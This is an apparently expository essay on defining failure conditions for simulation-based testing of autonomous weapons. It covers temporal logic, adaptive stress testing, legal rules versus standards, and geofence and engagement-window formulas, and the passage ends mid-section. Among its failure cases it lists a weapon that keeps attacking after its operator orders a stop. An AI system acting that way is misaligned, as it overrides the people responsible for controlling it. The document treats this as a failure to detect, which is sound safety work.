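# Defining Failure for the Automated Testing of Autonomous Weapons

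## Automated failure search and the definition of failure it needs

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Some types are decades old. Warships carry guns that, in automatic mode, track and shoot down incoming missiles. Several armed forces own loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target, such as an air-defence radar, and then dive into it. Newer designs rely on software trained on data, for example to recognise vehicles in camera images. Nobody can tell from such software's code what the weapon will do in every situation.

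Makers and buyers therefore need evidence of how the weapon behaves before they field it. Much of that evidence comes from simulation, in which the weapon's software runs inside a computer model of terrain, weather, sensors and other people. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) supported simulation for driverless cars because dangerous events are rare on real roads, real failures cost a great deal, and staging them raises ethical objections. The same reasons apply to weapons, and the ethical one is stronger because testers cannot put real civilians in the target area.

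In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) point out that every software update, retraining run or change of sensor can alter a system's behaviour and so calls for new evidence. They consider it infeasible to write representative defence scenarios by hand, because weather, hardware faults, enemy action and mission goals combine in too many ways. They also warn that simulated sensors and hardware differ from real ones, so testers have to find out which simulated failures would also occur in the field.

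In automated failure search, an algorithm writes the test scenarios. It runs the weapon's software in simulation many times and looks for runs that break a written requirement. Engineers developed the method largely for aircraft and cars, where the requirement usually concerns a collision. A weapon can also fail while every component works as designed, for example by selecting and destroying an ambulance or a friendly patrol. The algorithm can search for such attacks only after someone has defined, in a form a computer can check, what makes them failures.

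### Falsification

Falsification means searching simulated runs for one that breaks a requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual setting, in which testers treat the system as a black box, setting its inputs and reading its outputs without needing access to its internals. This suits software that is too complex to analyse or whose manufacturer keeps the code secret. For example, a requirement might be that an armed drone sharing airspace with a crewed friendly aircraft must stay more than 150 metres away from it.

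1. The testers build a simulator that contains the drone's software and an environment: the other aircraft, the wind, the radio links and the sensors that feed the software.
2. They choose the disturbances, which are the things the search may vary, and a range for each. Here these could be gusts, errors in the measured positions and the turns of the crewed aircraft.
3. A search algorithm sets a value for every disturbance at every time step, and the simulator runs the flight. The software and the environment stay fixed, so the disturbances alone determine what happens. Corso and colleagues write this as s = f(x), where x is the sequence of disturbances and s the sequence of states that follows from it.
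4. The simulator saves those states as a trace, the time-stamped record of one run.
5. A checking program evaluates the requirement on the trace. A trace that breaks the requirement is a counterexample. If the trace satisfies the requirement, the algorithm picks new disturbances and returns to step 3.

With only ten choices of disturbance per second, a sixty-second flight can unfold in 10⁶⁰ ways. Testers can pick runs at random, but Corso and colleagues note that this becomes inefficient or even intractable when counterexamples are rare, as they usually are in a mature system.

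A counterexample found by falsification proves that the simulated weapon can break the requirement, but a search that finds none shows only that none turned up with the disturbances and computing time used. To prove that no counterexample exists, engineers need formal verification, which considers every possible run of a mathematical model and has difficulty with large systems.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness margin

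Step 5 requires a verdict procedure, such as a formula, a table or a panel of people, to decide whether a trace failed. Corso and colleagues grant that natural language and human preferences are highly expressive. Testers still tend to prefer formal languages, which are less ambiguous and let a computer score a trace quickly. Speed matters because a search may need thousands of verdicts.

The language that testers of such systems widely use is signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time. Its smallest unit compares a signal with a number, as in d > 150, where d is the separation in metres. Larger formulas join such comparisons with "not", "and" and "or", and place them in time with "always" (written □), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). Each of the time operators can carry an interval. Corso and colleagues give two examples:

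- ◇[0,100] (d_goal < 10): at some moment in the next 100 seconds, the distance to the goal drops below 10 feet.
- □[0,∞] ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100): at no time are two aircraft both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

If a requirement says that something must happen eventually but sets no deadline, no finite run can violate it, because the event might still happen after the recording stops. The first formula sets a deadline, so a run in which 100 seconds pass without arrival is a counterexample.

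A formula gives a yes or a no. Its robustness margin gives a number for how far the trace is from breaking it, with a negative value when the trace has broken it. The computation starts from the smallest comparisons and works outwards, by rules of the kind that the computer scientists Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler published in 2010:

| Formula | Robustness margin at time t |
|---|---|
| d > c | d(t) − c |
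| d < c | c − d(t) |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A, over an interval | the smallest margin of A at any moment in the interval |
| eventually A, over an interval | the largest margin of A at any moment in the interval |

The rules follow from the meaning of the words. Two requirements joined by "and" fail as soon as either one fails, so the smaller of their margins is the margin for the pair. "Always" means "and" applied across every moment in the time period, and "eventually" means "or" applied across those moments.

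In the drone example the requirement reads □(d > 150). Suppose two runs give these separations in metres:

| Time | 0 s | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 900 | 480 | 220 | 510 |
| Second run | 900 | 430 | 160 | 390 |

Subtracting 150 from each entry of the first run gives 750, 330, 70 and 360. The smallest, 70, is the margin. The second run gives 750, 280, 10 and 240, so its margin is 10. Both runs satisfy the requirement, so a checker that returned only "pass" would give the search no basis for choosing between them.

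Corso and colleagues describe falsification as an optimisation problem in which the search looks for the disturbances x that minimise a cost c(x), with the robustness margin as the cost. After trying both flights, the search keeps the disturbances of the second, because its margin is smaller, and varies them, perhaps with a slightly stronger gust or an earlier turn. If a variation brings the aircraft within 140 metres, the margin is −10 and the search has found a counterexample.

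Formulas with several parts are harder to search. Under the rules above, the margin of the requirement on two aircraft at any instant is the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100. If the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart horizontally and 250 feet apart vertically, the two values are 500 and 150, so the margin is 500. If the vertical gap shrinks to 120 feet, the encounter becomes more dangerous but the margin is still 500. Corso and colleagues list among the known problems that variables with large values can dominate the margin and that the margin can change abruptly. Testers can rescale the variables. In the example, dividing each difference by its own threshold gives a margin of 1.5, which falls to 1.0 as the vertical gap shrinks. But rescaling generally requires the range of each variable, which testers may not know beforehand. The units in which a requirement is written can therefore affect how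 well it guides a search, even though they don't change its verdict on any trace.

### Adaptive stress testing

A genuine counterexample can still be useless to a tester. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) observes that in road traffic an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no driving software could avoid. A tester learns more from the failure that is most likely to happen. Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a search for that failure, usually by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to collect more of it.

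AST needs a probability model of the disturbances, which testers build from data or from expert knowledge, and a failure set E, which contains every simulator state that counts as a failure. The problem is then:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … over all sequences of disturbances, subject to s_end ∈ E

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s, and s_end is the last state of the run. The goal is to find the most probable run that ends in the failure set. The learning program's reward encodes the same goal.

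- If the run ends in E, it receives a fixed bonus R_E. This is the failure indicator.
- If the run ends outside E, it receives −d, where d is a miss distance that the tester defines to show how close the run came to a failure.
- At every step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.

The logarithm is needed because the program adds rewards, while the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Two steps with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.02, and ln 0.1 + ln 0.2 equals ln 0.02, about −3.9. A run with a larger sum is therefore more probable.

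The bonus must be large enough for an unlikely failure to outscore a likely harmless run. Suppose a harmless run has logarithms that add up to −5 and a miss distance of 10, so it scores −15. A failing run made of unlikely disturbances has logarithms that add up to −40. Without a bonus, the program would choose the harmless run, but a bonus of 100 raises the failing run's score to 60. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, achieve the same result with a penalty. A failure scores zero, and a run that ends without one loses a large amount. In their example of a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk, it loses 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between the two. They add that AST requires accurate models of all the actors and can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal.

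Lee and colleagues' formulation does not grade failures by severity. Once the program has found a failure, it searches only for more probable ones. If the failure set E is defined to contain every run in which a weapon hits a civilian, a search that has found a run with one victim gets no extra reward for finding a run with fifty.

The distance term is optional. When no usable measure of distance is available, Lee and colleagues replace the term with a large constant penalty, but the program then cannot distinguish runs that nearly failed from runs that came nowhere close. They report that a suitable distance measure can greatly speed up the search.

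#### The aircraft study

AST grew out of work on aircraft collision avoidance that Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center and others first published in 2015. They tested ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. Both systems track nearby traffic and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold.

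The FAA gave Lee and colleagues prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they could not see. Their search therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, and the same seeds reproduced the same flight. The simulated pilots flew according to a statistical model derived from radar records of US airspace. They obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the sensors had no noise, so the only disturbance was how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. Failure meant a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The distance term was the distance of closest approach, the shortest straight line between the aircraft during the encounter.

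The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none at any of the time budgets tested. Another search ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find runs in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, it returned 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed, in line with other evidence that ACAS X is the safer system.

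The 18 in 100 is the search's success rate, not the aircraft system's failure rate. Lee and colleagues started from situations likely to lead to trouble and steered the pilots towards it. In another evaluation, on nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near mid-air collision with a probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. For the other 82 of their 100 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no failure was reachable or the search had missed one.

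Many of the failures required pilots to fly unusually, for example by manoeuvring against the instruction before obeying it. A more important failure could occur with three aircraft, when the messages that coordinate them pair by pair conflicted for all three at once. All three then received the same instruction and closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, which gives some assurance that the simulator could expose real defects.

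#### A ship study from 2026

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied AST to a ship's collision-avoidance system. The learning program controlled two other ships by choosing up to five intermediate waypoints for each. It caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it was trained on, and the average over five separate training runs was 66.8. In some of the remaining situations, the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach their target.

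The system under test was deliberately simple. It slowed down and turned to starboard by a fixed angle, and it could respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness that the researchers knew of in advance. The result is therefore better evidence about the search than about commercial ships. The likelihood term also differs from the one in the aircraft study. Sitorus and colleagues did not base it on traffic statistics but rewarded small changes of course, so "likely" here describes smooth movement.

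They then made one change, letting the system turn to port. The trained program now caused collisions in 19 of the 100 situations, and in 55 after further training against both versions. A tester who had stopped before the further training would have judged the port-turning system much safer, although most of the drop in collisions came from using a program trained against the other version.

### Why collisions suit the method

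In all these studies the testers hardly had to argue about what a failure was. The simulator stores the position of every aircraft or ship, so a program can calculate their separation without anyone having to interpret the scene. Separation also changes gradually. A slightly earlier turn gives a slightly smaller gap, so a program can compare two harmless runs and continue from the one with the smaller gap. Lee and colleagues chose the distance of closest approach because it falls steadily as the flight paths come together.

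There is also little dispute about what counts as a failure. The thresholds of 500 and 100 feet are conventions, but the developers, the authority and the researchers all use them, and nobody argues that a near mid-air collision was a good outcome because of what one pilot believed at the time. The ship study involved more choice. Besides the ship's own collisions, Sitorus and colleagues counted as a failure any run in which it strayed from its route for too long, but they did not count a collision between the two other ships. Another tester could have defined failure differently, though hardly anyone would have left out the ship's own collisions.

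Even here, the closer pair of aircraft is not always the one that meets the definition of failure. An aircraft 150 feet directly above another is outside the definition of a near mid-air collision, but one 490 feet away horizontally and 90 feet vertically is inside it, at a straight-line distance of about 498 feet. Lee and colleagues avoid this kind of error by using the failure indicator to decide whether a run has failed and the distance only to steer runs that have not.

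Collision distance is a much less meaningful measure of failure for weapons. A guided weapon that passes close to its target has nearly succeeded, and one that hits has a miss distance of zero whether the target was a tank or a school bus. Sofia and colleagues propose redirecting a search tool from automatic braking in cars to a drone's navigation or target-identification software, with jamming or spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) as the objective instead of collision distance. They have not yet validated this under adversarial conditions. If it works, the tool will find signals that cause the software to make errors, but testers will still have to decide which errors amount to a wrong attack.

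### Wrong engagements

The failures in question include the following:

- The weapon fires on its own side or on an ally.
- It attacks a civilian, a civilian building or vehicle, or a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.
- It attacks a lawful target although the harm to civilians that its user should expect is out of proportion to the military gain.
- It attacks outside the area or after the period that the commander authorised, or strikes a protected place such as a hospital.
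- It carries on after the operator has ordered it to stop, or acts so fast that the operator never had the chance.
- It attacks in a way that the other side takes for the start of a wider war.

In all of these cases, a trace can record perfect flight and a perfect hit. Whether the run failed depends on who or what the target was, what the commander had permitted, what the user could have expected beforehand, and how an opponent would interpret the act. A program can measure some of this, such as the distance to the edge of an authorised area, but there is no comparable measurement for a person's identity or for whether a given number of civilian deaths is excessive.

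The standards that militaries apply to these cases come partly from international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight a war. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

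An armed force's rules of engagement are its orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. They can be stricter than the law and can differ between missions. Sofia and colleagues include the software that enforces these rules among the functions an armed force can change without changing the hardware. A test requirement derived from the rules for one deployment may therefore be wrong for the next, even on the same drone.

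## Which legal and military limits can be written as formulas

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because the lawmaker has decided in advance what counts as too fast and a police officer needs only a speed reading to apply it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because someone must decide afterwards whether a driver went too fast in the circumstances. Among military limits, an order not to fire north of a river is a rule, and the ban on attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm is a standard.

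*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) had already treated the precision of a law as a question of cost. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976), which draws mainly on contract law, connects the choice between rules and standards with 150 years of moral, economic and political dispute.

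Automated search strengthens the case for rules, because testers must apply a limit again to every simulated run. If three military lawyers each need ten minutes to judge a run, a search of 10,000 runs takes 5,000 hours of their time. Checking all 10,000 against a formula takes seconds, but somebody still has to do the work of writing the formula. A tester who replaces "excessive" with a number makes a decision that the lawmaker left to commanders and courts, and may have no authority to do so.

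### Three questions for a failure condition

A court applying a standard can hear witnesses and find out what the driver knew, but a checking program has only a formula and a trace. Testers can ask three questions about any formula before they use it to decide which runs are failures.

1. Does the simulator record every term in the formula? Every trace contains speed, position and time. It shows whether a person is a fighter only if the scenario's author gave that person a label, and it rarely contains anything that corresponds to military advantage. When a term is missing, testers may substitute something that the simulator does store, such as whether the person carries a rifle. In some regions shepherds carry rifles too.
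2. As of what moment, and on whose information, should a reviewer judge the act? Suppose a weapon destroys a lorry that it had identified as a missile launcher, and the lorry was full of refugees. The simulator stores the ground truth, meaning what is actually so in the simulated world, and by that measure the attack is an outcome failure. It is a decision failure only if the attack was wrong on the information available at the time. The law of war largely judges commanders by what they knew or should have known when they decided.
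3. Would competent reviewers agree on the verdict? Testers can find out by giving the same traces to several military lawyers separately. If nearly all of them agree, a formula that reproduces their verdict loses little. If they split, any threshold takes one side of the dispute, and the resulting counterexamples look more certain than they are.

A speed limit is easy to write as a formula because the simulator records the car's speed, the driver's beliefs do not affect whether the car exceeded the limit, and two officers with the same reading reach the same verdict.

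### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive formulas

A failure condition is over-inclusive when it flags runs that competent reviewers would accept, and under-inclusive when it misses runs that they would call failures. A single condition can be both. For example, the minimum age for signing a binding contract exists to protect people who lack mature judgment, but it excludes some prudent seventeen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults.

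Testers might define failure for a weapon as hitting a vehicle that displays a red cross, which is easy to check in a simulator that records markings. This definition is over-inclusive because a marked ambulance can lose its protection if soldiers fire from it, though normally only after they have ignored a warning. It is under-inclusive because it omits the wounded in an unmarked farm truck, who are also legally protected.

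Testers can reduce both errors by adding detail. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after the act, so a rule may have as many exceptions as its drafter wants. But each exception takes time to draft and adds new terms. An exception for attacks on misused ambulances would require the simulator to record who fired from the ambulance, whether anyone sent a warning and how long the crew had to respond. Someone would also have to decide how much time is enough.

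An over-inclusive condition is easier for testers to notice than an under-inclusive one, because it produces false counterexamples that reviewers can read and discard. An under-inclusive condition leaves some failures unreported, so an unsafe weapon can look safe. Testers who are unsure where to set a threshold therefore have a reason to set it too strictly and review the results by hand, although a search that optimises against the formula may then return little except false counterexamples.

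### Traffic law in temporal logic

Traffic codes also mix rules with standards, and engineers have worked for years to formalise them. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) survey this work in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. One group put highway rules from the German traffic code into temporal logic, including keeping a safe distance and passing only on the left. Another formalised rules for interstate driving under German law and the Vienna Convention, a treaty on road traffic, and later added rules for traffic lights and right of way at urban intersections.

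In simplified form, some of the German provisions look like this:

| Provision | Formula | What the engineers must add |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | □(v ≤ v_max) | Nothing beyond the limit on that road |
| Do not cross the line on a red light | □(red → ¬crossing) | Nothing, if the simulator records the light and the line |
| Overtake on the left | □(overtaking → on the left) | When overtaking begins and ends |
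| Keep a safe distance | □(d ≥ d_safe) | Reaction time and braking strength |
| Do not brake hard without a compelling reason | □(hard braking → reason) | A number for "hard" and a list of reasons |

The safe-distance provision lies between a rule and a standard. The German code generally requires enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly, and from that purpose engineers can derive a formula:

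d_safe = v·t + v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f)

Here v is the speed of the following car, t its reaction time and a its braking strength, while v_f and a_f are the speed and braking strength of the car in front. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second and brake at 8 metres per second squared, a reaction time of one second requires a gap of 30 metres. A reaction time of half a second, plausible for a computer, requires 15 metres. If the following car reacts in one second but brakes at only 6 metres per second squared, the required gap rises to about 49 metres. A gap of 25 metres is therefore lawful under the second set of assumptions and a failure under the other two.

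Manas and colleagues suggest that the robustness margin of signal temporal logic helps with nuanced provisions such as keeping a "sufficient" distance. The margin can guide a search but can't help choose the limit, and they think legal experts need to check that engineers' thresholds are defensible. Sometimes the lawmaker sets the limit. The German traffic code required drivers to leave a sufficient gap when overtaking a cyclist until 2020, when an amendment fixed the minimum at 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. A commander can likewise set a number in the rules of engagement for testers to apply.

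Rules can also conflict. A car may have to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle, and if testers join all the requirements with "and", that run counts as a failure. Some researchers instead use a "rulebook", which ranks the rules so that a lower-priority one can be broken to satisfy a higher one. Few people would object to ranking collision avoidance above lane markings. To rank a weapon's rules, a commander would have to decide, for example, whether protecting a friendly patrol under fire comes before an order to stay out of a district.

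### Obligations

A formula in temporal logic describes what happens in a run, whereas law concerns what someone ought to do. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) show why "always" cannot simply stand for "obligatory". In the usual logic, if p is always true then p is true now, so a car with a duty to stay in its lane would necessarily stay in it, and the logic could not represent a car that breaks its duty. Nor could it sensibly determine what the car should do after a breach, because the breach would contradict the duty and any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

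Falsification avoids most of this problem because the tester evaluates the formula on a trace rather than asserting that it is true of the weapon. A breach then gives a negative margin. A duty that arises after a breach can be a separate requirement, for example that a weapon that has entered a forbidden area must leave it within thirty seconds.

A single trace does not record what else the weapon could have done. Deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, can represent these alternatives. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a version in which the future branches like a tree, and each action rules out some of the branches. An agent deliberately brings about a result only if its action guarantees the result and the result was not inevitable. It ought to bring about any result that all of its best actions guarantee. They used this logic to analyse Responsibility-Sensitive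 Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel proposed, and found that the rules have undesirable consequences.

The method requires someone to give every branch a value. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also assume, for simplicity, that all agents share a common goal. That is reasonable for drivers who all want to avoid collisions, but an enemy does not share the weapon's goal.

### Arkin's ethical governor

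Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied deontic logic to lethal force in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. His ethical governor is a program that stands between a weapon's targeting software and its trigger and checks each lethal action before the weapon carries it out. It holds the laws of war and the rules of engagement as lists of constraints. The weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation, such as an order to attack a type of target, does. A search could use the same condition as a requirement on traces:

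□(fire → no prohibition applies ∧ at least one obligation applies)

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, repeats an example from the book. A drone flies a fixed path and is authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside kill zones its commanders drew beforehand. In the second zone it meets an enemy convoy. A hospital is a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a single taxi is to the south.

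The simulator can check that the convoy is inside the kill zone and that small convoys are on the list. The prohibition on excessive harm is much harder to check because it depends on how many people are in the hospital and apartments, what the drone's commander could know about them, and how much the convoy matters. The example also begins after the drone has correctly identified the convoy, so it leaves out the step where many wrong engagements would start.

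People therefore still choose the constraints, draw the zones and decide what an attack is worth. Arkin's group showed in simulation that a prototype could apply such constraints in a few scenes the developers had scripted. Those scenes are weak evidence of how often the governor would approve a wrong attack.

In newer work on testing funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, Arkin and colleagues propose to generate many variants of a mission, run the weapon through them in simulation, and combine the results with scores for the mission's difficulty and the weapon's capability. The weapon then receives a readiness level. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, one means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers are percentage improvements over that baseline. Letters record merits beyond what the law requires, such as deliberate efforts to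 reduce civilian harm.

Those percentages make sense only if there is a scale on which one lawful attack can be, say, 20% better than another, and competent reviewers might not agree on one. Arkin and colleagues say the supporting knowledge graph is still under development and report no test results.

### Naval mission ontologies

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, formalise a whole mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area (*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, 2022). A vehicle can leave each goal by succeeding, by failing beyond recovery, or by recognising that the goal now conflicts with an ethical constraint. In the last case the mission moves to a different goal, such as consulting a human commander before any use of lethal force.

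They then translate the chart into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations from which software can draw logical conclusions. The relation canExecute links a vehicle to the goals it can complete, and canIdentify links it to the constraints it can recognise are about to be broken. Software can use these entries to check that the vehicle can complete its goals and to prove that no path through the chart breaks a constraint.

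The proof covers only the plan. Brutzman and colleagues leave the conditions for success and the signs of an imminent breach to text and diagrams for developers and commanders. They also assume that the vehicle can interpret its surroundings well enough to notice a breach. Suppose a plan forbids firing on fishing boats, and the planner enters that the drone can identify them. The proof succeeds even if the drone's camera cannot tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat at dusk. Falsification could test that entry by varying the light, waves and angle of view to look for conditions in which the drone treats a real fishing boat as a target.

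The group built a simulation tool for rehearsing missions, and its earlier work included sea trials with two underwater vehicles. The 2022 paper does not measure how reliably a vehicle obeys a constraint on the use of force. It does report that the ontology language does not assume that different names refer to different things, so the software sometimes treated two separate entities as one. That would be a serious mistake in a list of targets and protected ships.

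### Rules of engagement as legal clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes turning orders into contract-like documents that a computer can execute. The proposal covers AI agents of all kinds and has a section on defence. Each autonomous system would have a registry entry that ties it to a responsible legal person. Planners would write the rules of engagement, targeting directives and commander's intent as clauses attached to that entry. They could pair a paragraph of an ordinary operation order with a programmable clause that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids and any notice it requires.

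A component called the legal interlock would check each act against the clauses before the system carries it out. It could allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person or forward it to another authority for a decision. For some kinds of attack, planners could require separate approval from several officers.

Blycha and colleagues divide the clauses much as lawyers divide rules from standards. They write thresholds, boundaries, expiry dates and ceilings as code, and use words for clauses about whether a judgment was reasonable or whether an agent kept to the spirit of its instructions. Unless the drafters provide otherwise, a separate component called a semantic evaluator assesses the act against the text. For attacks, the commander and the legal officer still make the judgments of distinction and proportionality, and the evaluator may only inform those judgments.

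Earlier attempts to turn legislation into code support this division. Computer scientists expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, and French tax officials use a programming language designed for statutes. But Blycha and colleagues note that most such work is still at the pilot stage and mostly deals with areas such as benefits and tax.

The proposal has not yet been shown to work for weapons. Blycha and colleagues use a fictional search-and-rescue drone as their worked example and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They describe their claims about preventing failures as design claims that need a formal specification, and simulations comparing the harm AI agents cause with and without the system were still running when they wrote the paper.

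Their treatment of changing law is still useful for testing. They argue that a legal record needs both the date on which a provision applied and the version in force at the time of the evaluation. A trace of an armed drone would likewise have to record which version of the rules of engagement the drone carried, because commanders may have changed them after it lost contact.

Testers who reuse such clauses as requirements also need to evaluate them on different data. An interlock can use only the data from the weapon's own systems. If the checking program uses the same data, it will report that the interlock blocked every forbidden attack, even in a run where false satellite signals led the drone into the wrong valley. To detect that failure, the program has to use the drone's true position in the simulator.

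## Forbidden places and times: geofences, no-strike lists and engagement windows

A commander who authorises an autonomous weapon can limit where and when it may strike. The permitted area may be a polygon on a map, which becomes a geofence once the weapon's software enforces it. Some places inside the area, such as hospitals, remain off limits, and permission to strike often ends at a set time. A simulator records position and time in every run, so these limits are among the easiest to write as formulas.

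### Signed distance to a boundary

The signed distance of a point, written σ(p), is its distance to the nearest part of the boundary, counted as positive inside the permitted area and negative outside it. A ban on impacts outside the area then reads:

□(impact → σ(p) > 0)

Here p is the place where the weapon lands. The formula puts no condition on moments without an impact. To make the margin ignore those moments too, testers choose a number larger than any distance in the scenario and give "impact" that value when an impact occurs and its negative otherwise. The margin of the run is then the signed distance at the moment of impact, or the smallest one if there are several impacts. If the weapon never fires, the margin is the large number. This is a vacuous pass, meaning that the run satisfies the requirement only because the situation it governs never arose.

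Signed distance guides a search well because the margin never jumps. If an impact moves by one metre, the margin changes by at most one metre.

Testers can also build the area from simple comparisons. For a rectangle that extends 4,000 metres east and 3,000 metres north from its south-west corner, the condition is 0 < x < 4,000 and 0 < y < 3,000. An impact at x = 3,950 and y = 1,400 is 3,950 metres from the west side, 50 from the east, 1,400 from the south and 1,600 from the north. The smallest distance, 50 metres, is both the margin and the signed distance.

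An impact 300 metres east and 400 metres north of a rectangular geofence's north-east corner is 500 metres outside, but comparing its coordinates with the sides of the rectangle gives a margin of −400. This error is harmless because the verdict is still right. A worse error arises when testers make an L-shaped area by joining two adjoining rectangles with "or". An impact on the line where the rectangles meet then has a margin of zero, even if the real boundary is a kilometre away, and a search may waste time steering weapons towards that line. Testers can avoid this by computing the distance from the outline of the whole area.

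For a protected site the sign is reversed, because the weapon has to stay outside. If d(p, S) is the distance from the impact to the outline of site S, and s is the required stand-off distance, the requirement is:

□(impact → d(p, S) > s)

The margin is d − s, where d is the distance from the impact to a protected site and s is the required stand-off distance. With several sites, the margin is the smallest of these values. Measuring d from a site's centre point instead of its outline can make a failure look like a pass. Suppose a hospital is 240 metres long, the stand-off distance is 100 metres and the database holds only the hospital's centre point. An impact 170 metres from the centre, along the building's long axis, passes by 70 metres. But it is 50 metres from the end wall, so it fails by 50 metres when measured from the outline.

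### Which event the formula measures

Suppose a weapon aims at a vehicle 200 metres inside the boundary. Wind carries the weapon 150 metres towards the boundary, so it lands 50 metres inside, and its blast and fragments reach 100 metres from the point of impact.

| Requirement | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The aim point is inside the area | 200 m | Pass |
| The impact is inside the area | 50 m | Pass |
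| All effects are inside the area | 50 − 100 = −50 m | Fail |

A commander who orders "no strikes outside the area" might mean any of these. People living across the line care about the effects, so that is the natural test of the outcome:

□(impact → σ(p) − r > 0)

Here r is the distance the effects reach. A single radius is a simplification, since walls and fuses change how far fragments travel. The other two tests help engineers find the cause of a failure. A run that fails on the aim point suggests a fault in target selection or navigation, while one that fails only on effects suggests the weapon was allowed to aim too close to the edge.

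Planners can deal with the second problem in advance. If the weapon lands at most 150 metres from its aim point and its effects reach 100 metres, every aim point should be at least 250 metres inside the geofence. The vehicle in the example would then be out of bounds. This buffer reduces the rectangle above from 12 square kilometres to 8.75, so the commander loses about a quarter of the area in which the weapon could find targets.

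Time limits also require a choice of which event to measure. For an event at time t, the margin is the smaller of t − t_open and t_close − t. Suppose the window closes at 14:00:00 and the weapon releases a bomb at 13:59:40, which lands 45 seconds later. The margin is 20 seconds if t is the time of release and −25 seconds if t is the time of impact.

The reason for the window should determine whether it applies to weapon release or impact. If refugees will start crossing the area at 14:00, the time of impact matters. If the window only marks the end of one officer's shift in command, the time of release may be the better choice. The order "engage until 14:00" doesn't specify which event counts, so whoever writes the formula has to ask.

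Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), holds that each selection and engagement of a target is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because a person can make the legal assessments only up to that moment. Under this view, the user must judge beforehand every strike that could occur, over the whole area and period.

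On this view, the place and time of a typical strike matter little to testers. If a munition can circle for two hours, they need to know about its latest possible strike and the one closest to the boundary. Falsification is a search for such extremes.

An order usually limits both place and time, and joining the two requirements with "and" compares metres with seconds. If the margins are 50 metres and 20 seconds, the combined margin is the smaller number, 20, so the search treats the time limit as the closer one. But a weapon flying at 100 metres per second could cross those 50 metres in half a second, so it may be much nearer to breaking the area limit. Testers can rescale the margins, as with the two aircraft, or run a separate search for each limit.

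### How a no-strike list is made

A staff officer can draw a permitted area in minutes, but many organisations must work continuously to maintain a list of every protected site in a country. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, describe that work in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US forces.

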